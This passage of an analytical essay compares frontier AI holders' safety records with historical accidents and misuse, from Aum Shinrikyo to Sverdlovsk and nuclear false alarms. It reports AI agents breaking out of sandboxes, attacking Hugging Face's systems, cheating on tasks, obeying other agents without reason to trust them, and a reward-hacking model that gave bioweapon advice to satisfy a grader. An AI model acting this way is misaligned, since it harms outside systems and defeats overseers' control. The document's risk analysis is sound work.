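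Outside testers can still be a weak point. Some organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic has asked all of them to follow a list of practices. Testers should check that a sandbox is sealed, make sure that each task has a solution, and tell the model what it may not do. For example, they should tell it "You should not access the internet" rather than say that it has no access, which may turn out to be false. These are sensible rules, and Anthropic can withhold a model from a tester that breaks them, but nobody has that power over someone who tests a downloaded model.

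OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be as rigorous as aviation safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", so it isn't yet a standard that developers can be held to.

Anthropic has set better terms for outside scrutiny than OpenAI did. Its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. If METR uses that access well, it should be able to report more about why the safeguards failed than it could at OpenAI.

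### Why the accidents came from highly graded companies

These incidents don't fit well with the idea that the least careful holders determine the risk. If that were true of accidents, the worst ones should have come from companies like xAI or Mistral, or from people running downloaded models. They didn't, and there are three plausible explanations.

The number of runs can matter more than how carefully a holder runs its agents. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Taking that as a rough baseline, suppose a careless holder's agents were 50 times as likely to break in somewhere, or about one run in 470. If this holder made 100 runs, it would have a 19% chance of at least one break-in. A developer with Anthropic's rate that made 100,000 runs would have a 99% chance.

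The calculation treats each run as independent, although four of the six were runs of the same badly designed test. The rate should also be much lower for ordinary work, where nobody has told the agent to hack anything and the usual safeguards are on. But the developer would have to be enormously safer per agent to make up for running a thousand times as many.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that exposure may matter even more than this. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A single agent with an impossible task would have had no other agent to share its discoveries with. When agents can find one another, doubling their number could more than double the risk.

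Another explanation is that **careful companies find and disclose more**. Anthropic learned of its incidents only because it looked for them. Neither of the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. A company that kept few records, or never searched them, could have had the same incidents without knowing. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor way to compare companies.

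This explains the small incidents better than the large one. Hugging Face discovered the July attack without OpenAI's help, and its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. A less careful company could have kept quiet, but it would have struggled to hide such a large attack for long. It is more likely that no such company had yet run agents this capable in such numbers than that several had and nobody noticed.

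The remaining explanation is that **the grades don't measure operational care**. OpenAI's failures included a monitor that wasn't switched on, a warning that didn't reach the right people and a bad decision by on-call staff. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, and that set-up was wrong. A company could have an excellent safety framework and still make all these mistakes. The grades rest mostly on published policies and test results, which reveal little about whether staff check things like network settings.

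The grades also correspond poorly to how agents behave in tests. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among its most recent reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Both companies have a C in the index, yet Hydrogen cheated 23 times as often as Astra. It also cheated more than twice as often as Neon, which is from the same company.

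Cheating on ordinary tasks is usually harmless, but the Hugging Face attack began as an attempt to cheat. Astra's low rate may be partly due to what OpenAI learned from the attack, since the company has been training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. All four models are closed, so their rates don't show whether agents built on open-weight models cheat more.

Each of the three explanations probably accounts for part of the pattern. Exposure seems the most important for the Hugging Face attack, because the attack needed so many agents. Poor operational care explains why nobody stopped the agents. Better detection mainly explains why we know so much about Anthropic's smaller incidents.

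Care still matters. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, identified by its own checks, in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged problems in more than 10% of them. A developer that never checks its training tasks could easily train a model like the one in the experiment by accident. If that developer then ran the model on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would probably be more dangerous than either company.

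### Private users' agents

Private users run far fewer agents each, but often with fewer precautions. OpenClaw, a free open-source program that became popular in early 2026, lets people keep an agent running on their own computer, give it access to their files, email and online accounts, and leave it to work unattended. Such an agent starts with internet access, which OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to get. These agents also have no security team to notice if something goes wrong.

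One such agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A flaw in a program that thousands of people run is a greater worry. Their agents can also meet online. In July, some of OpenAI's agents followed instructions from other agents without good reason to trust them, and private users' agents could well do the same.

A few people will also give an agent a destructive aim on purpose. In 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity. It searched the web for information about nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing. The models of the time were far too weak to do real harm this way. ChaosGPT also relied on OpenAI's models through an API, so OpenAI could have cut it off.

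Both limits are less reassuring now. Someone who gave the same instructions to one of the best open-weight models would have a much more capable agent, and no developer could turn it off. In August, OpenAI said it expected open models to soon match the hacking abilities of the models in the July attack, and warned that attackers would deliberately set up groups of agents like the one that had formed by accident.

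A lack of computing power would still limit most private users. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, and the agents that drove it used an unusually large amount of computing power. A hobbyist couldn't afford to run that many agents for days, but a criminal gang might be able to, and a state certainly could.

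## What the observed companies say about holders nobody has graded

Nobody has graded the governments, criminal gangs and private users who might run agents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, which are weak evidence about everyone else because they are few and unusual.

### The chance that the least careful holder is ungraded

Suppose for now that each holder is equally likely to be the least careful. If n holders have grades and m don't, the chance that the least careful one is ungraded is m/(n + m). With nine graded companies, that chance is 10% if there is one ungraded holder, 53% if there are ten and 92% if there are a hundred. The formula works however much holders differ in how careful they are, because it depends only on their ranking.

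SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks provide a small check on the formula. SaferAI scored twelve companies, five of which are in the index, so the formula gives a 58% chance that the lowest scorer is one of the seven outside it. The lowest scorer was Cohere, which is outside the index. This single result proves very little, but it shows how easily a short list can leave out the lowest scorer from a longer one.

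The number m is hard to estimate because it should include only holders whose models are capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody has a list of those. It is more than zero, because Moonshot AI, which made the best open model available in early December 2026, isn't in the index.

### Why the nine companies are unusual

The graded companies are not a random sample of holders. The Future of Life Institute chose them using a public ranking of models' abilities from April 2026, and looked for continued investment in frontier AI. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

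Companies chosen this way are prominent, so they get a lot of attention from customers, courts and the press. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. Journalists have uncovered practices that the companies hadn't disclosed, and the institute used this reporting as evidence.

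This attention doesn't always favour caution. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that cared more about the contract might have agreed.

Still, someone who runs a downloaded model in private has no customers to lose and is unlikely to hear from reporters. This probably makes the ungraded holders less careful on the whole. If there are ten of them, and each is three times as likely as each graded company to be the least careful, the chance that the least careful holder is ungraded rises from 53% to 77%. If each is instead only a third as likely, perhaps because most are hospitals and banks with their own regulators, the chance falls from 53% to 27%.

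Governments are the hardest holders to assess. Biology has a similar problem with laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of research on biosecurity, cites an expert who said that no official international database of these laboratories exists and that governments don't have to acknowledge having them. A consulting company said that accidents happen there and nobody reports them. If governments can keep these laboratories secret, they can easily do the same with a copy of a model.

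### How much worse the worst holder could be

The ranking formula gives the chance that the least careful holder is ungraded, but not how dangerous that holder is. That danger depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly holders become rarer as risk increases.

The table compares three invented patterns of how risk varies among holders. In each, holders have on average a 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. In the first pattern, every risk between zero and 0.04% is equally common. In the exponential pattern, most holders are below the average, and each equal increase in the risk level divides the number of holders above it by the same factor. In the power law with exponent 2, every holder has a risk of at least 0.01%, and doubling the risk level divides the number of holders above it by four.

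| Pattern of risk | Expected worst of 10 holders | Expected worst of 1,000 holders | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, up to a limit | 0.036% | 0.040% | 1.1 times |
| Exponential | 0.059% | 0.15% | 2.6 times |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 0.057% | 0.56% | 9.9 times |

If danger is spread evenly from zero up to a limit L, the expected danger of the worst of k holders is L × k/(k + 1). With ten holders, this is close to the limit, so adding another 990 raises it by only about a tenth. Under the power law, it grows roughly with the square root of k, so having a hundred times as many holders makes the worst one about ten times as dangerous.

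With ten holders, the exponential pattern and the power law give nearly the same worst case. Even exact measurements of the risk at all nine graded companies would probably not show which pattern is right, because the patterns differ mainly in rare holders that a small sample usually misses. Nine holders picked at random have only a 9% chance of including one from the most dangerous 1%.

The grades are also much less informative than exact risks would be, because nobody knows how to convert a grade into a probability. If losing one grade point doubled a company's risk per run, Mistral's lower grade would make it five times as dangerous per run as Anthropic. If it multiplied the risk by ten, Mistral would be more than 200 times as dangerous. The scale also stops at zero, so a company with no safety policies and a gang that rents out hacking agents would both get an F.

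The companies' record so far doesn't settle the matter either. None of the nine has caused a catastrophe. But if each had run a 10% risk every year for three years, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If each had run a 2% annual risk, which would be alarmingly high, the chance would be 58%. Models were also much weaker three years ago.

The shape of the tail matters more for misuse than for accidents. If the 1,000 holders' failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 18% under all three patterns, because it depends only on the average risk. Even under the power law, the worst holder contributes less than 3% of the total, so a very dangerous holder need not be the main source of accidents, although a much heavier tail would change this. An attacker looking for a model that will help him, however, can choose the worst holder.

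### Whether skill limits the reckless

Having many careless holders is less worrying if the most careless are also the least able to do damage. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, examine a similar question in biology. They model a biological disaster as a chain of steps that an actor must complete, and assume that powerful actors are rare and weak ones common. If the chain is long, the culprit is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

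To see why, suppose ten governments each complete any given step of a task 90% of the time, and 100,000 amateurs each complete it 10% of the time. If all of them tried a task with six steps, about five governments would succeed, and there would be only about a one-in-ten chance that any amateur did. If AI could do three of those steps for anyone who asked, about seven governments and 100 amateurs would succeed. AI would have helped the governments only a little but made the amateurs the main danger.

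We can use a few cases from the history of dangerous technologies to test whether disasters came from marginal groups or major powers. There are too few for statistics, and someone looking for examples on either side could find them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was malicious and reckless but did not cause a catastrophe, which suggests that those traits are not enough. The Japanese cult came to believe that it should bring on the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological weapons programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the programme the most extensive of its kind yet found outside a government.

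The cult's biological attacks failed completely. In 1990 it sprayed large amounts of what it hoped was botulinum toxin near American naval bases, an airport and Japan's parliament, and nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but was not poisoned. The cult later tried anthrax, but its material was almost certainly harmless. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved either problem, several others would still have stopped it.

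The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people, and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing thirteen and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. But its equipment was unreliable. In an earlier attempt to kill a rival religious leader, the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators.

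Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). He attributed the difference between the two programmes to experience. In remarks quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult had money and scientists, but nobody with the right practical experience.

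The cult was reckless and had little capability, and the two were probably connected. Bleek attributes its failure as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the work. It had a short attention span and gave little thought to technical problems. People who don't bother with precautions may also be bad at work that demands patience.

But the cult kept trying after its failures, and the authorities missed the warning signs. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings during the anthrax attempts, the police took samples but didn't test them until after the Tokyo attack two years later. Before 1995, any list of the groups most likely to use such weapons could easily have left out Aum.

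### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

An accident at a Soviet military laboratory killed more people than the cult killed deliberately. In early April 1979, a worker at Compound 19, an anthrax production plant in Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent. Nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, give the official toll as 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true figure may be higher, since the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

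The plant belonged to one of the world's most powerful states, and its workers had the practical skill that Aum's lacked. They had complained about clogged filters, neglected maintenance and spores in the air. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes the plant as an industrial production facility that "proved deficient". A small laboratory with equally bad maintenance would probably have released much less.

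Secrecy made the carelessness harder to correct. Senior officers at the plant knew about the accident but didn't tell the city's officials or the defence ministry in Moscow. The authorities then blamed contaminated meat, and the government didn't admit the truth for thirteen years. No outside body could have graded the plant, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons and denied making any.

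Another serious accident at an established institution, besides Sverdlovsk, happened in 1955, when Cutter Laboratories, a licensed American manufacturer, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues report that it left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. Cutter is a better example of the careless competitor than Aum, because several firms made the same vaccine and Cutter made it badly enough to cause an outbreak. But it could do so only because hundreds of thousands of people received its vaccine. Another manufacturer, Wyeth, was responsible for 37 cases, according to a report that neither the public nor the health authorities saw at the time.

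Together, these cases suggest that a lack of skill can hold back people who want to do harm, but that skill doesn't make an institution careful. They also suggest that a careless holder does the most damage when it works on a large scale.

### Nuclear close calls

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a technology that could kill millions by accident. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody came close to using them. Nine involved the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, which had by far the most weapons and the most elaborate systems for controlling them. Two involved India and Pakistan, one Britain and one Israel.

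Some of the American incidents began with trivial faults. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Documents the Archive published later show that the warning screens had displayed 1,400 missiles.

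In June 1980, NORAD's computers reported two missiles and then 200, apparently because of a faulty 46-cent chip, and the air force ordered bomber crews to start their engines. During either this false alarm or one in November 1979, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling President Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Lewis and colleagues date this call to June 1980, while the National Security Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 1979.

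The Soviet system was no better. In September 1983 its satellites wrongly reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning on at once, but he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported it as a false alarm. Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise, Able Archer 83, which some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger".

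Both superpowers had procedures and trained staff, and the Americans compared several warning systems before acting, so neither was reckless in the way Aum was. But both kept thousands of weapons ready around the clock for decades, which gave rare errors many chances to happen. The close calls therefore support the view that exposure can matter more than care.

The recorded close calls do not show that smaller nuclear powers were safer. The superpowers had one about every seven years from 1949, when both had the bomb, to 2014, when Lewis and colleagues published their list. Counting from their 1998 nuclear tests, India and Pakistan had one every eight years with far fewer weapons, so their record per weapon looks much worse. Two incidents are too few to be sure, and both grew out of a conflict between the two countries rather than a technical fault.

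A more recent accident shows that small nuclear powers make operational mistakes as well. In March 2022, India's air force accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that nobody was hurt and that the air force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. Pakistan could have mistaken the missile for the start of an attack.

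The list also depends on who kept records and released them. Much of what we know about the American alarms comes from declassified documents. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and they warn against treating that lack of information as a sign of safety. The same caution applies to AI developers that have reported no accidents. A more basic problem with learning from close calls is that people can study only the ones they survived.

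### What copying changes

The most serious problem with the comparison to AI is that models can be copied. Aum had money and determination, but it couldn't copy a good microbiologist's experience, so it had to start almost from nothing. Someone who downloads a model gets the skill that its developer spent years and a great deal of money creating, and a careless user's copy is as capable as a careful user's. The link between recklessness and incompetence, which seems to have protected people from Aum, could therefore be much weaker for AI.

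For now, the three companies with the highest grades for care also make the strongest closed models. But open models catch up within months, so this protects people mainly from the newest abilities.

The risk from a copied model depends on what it is used for. A hacker can carry out an entire attack with software, so a copied model may supply nearly everything the hacker lacks. A biological attack also takes laboratory work, which requires practical skill that the weights alone don't provide. The model's advice could replace some of a teacher's help, but it is unclear how much.

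Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks that biology will continue to protect us from weak actors. He thinks that finding out how a new organism would spread in the real world is by far the hardest step in making one that could cause a global catastrophe, because it depends on information about people and their environment that no amount of intelligence can work out in advance. He concludes that only well-resourced groups that intend harm could succeed, and that governments should concentrate on detecting those groups' large research programmes instead of restricting everyone's access to biotechnology.

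*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was too hard to use, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. Since AI might make biological weapons much more accessible, the post favours measures to stop attackers with few resources, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and better safeguards on AI models.

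Aum's history fits both views, because the cult had the motive and failed for lack of skill. The two views differ on whether AI can supply the missing skill. Montague's argument is strongest for entirely new organisms. He expects doctors to recognise a familiar disease quickly enough to control it, but that doesn't always happen. An old flu strain returned in 1977 and spread around the world, and Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to a laboratory accident in China or the Soviet Union. Most of the infections were mild, but if an accident can spread a disease that far, it is hard to be confident that only a large, deliberate programme could cause a biological catastrophe.

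AI also removes some of the human judgement that helped in the nuclear cases. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told Carter after the 1980 alarms that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Petrov was such a safeguard. Thousands of AI agents can act without waiting for human judgement, even while the people in charge are asleep. A holder can require human approval for dangerous actions, but the least careful holders are the least likely to do so.

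Nuclear weapons programmes are also easier to find than holders of frontier AI, because they need special materials and large facilities. Only about ten countries have ever built a bomb. Training a frontier model takes enough computing power to attract notice, but running a copied one takes much less, and renting the machines for it looks like ordinary business. AI inspectors would have to watch far more holders, with much less evidence to help find them.

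The ungraded holder most worrying for an accident may be one that has a capable model and a lot of computing power and, like the plant at Sverdlovsk, operates in strict secrecy. Its staff might be skilled and well-meaning and still ignore a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, but outsiders would be much less likely to find out.
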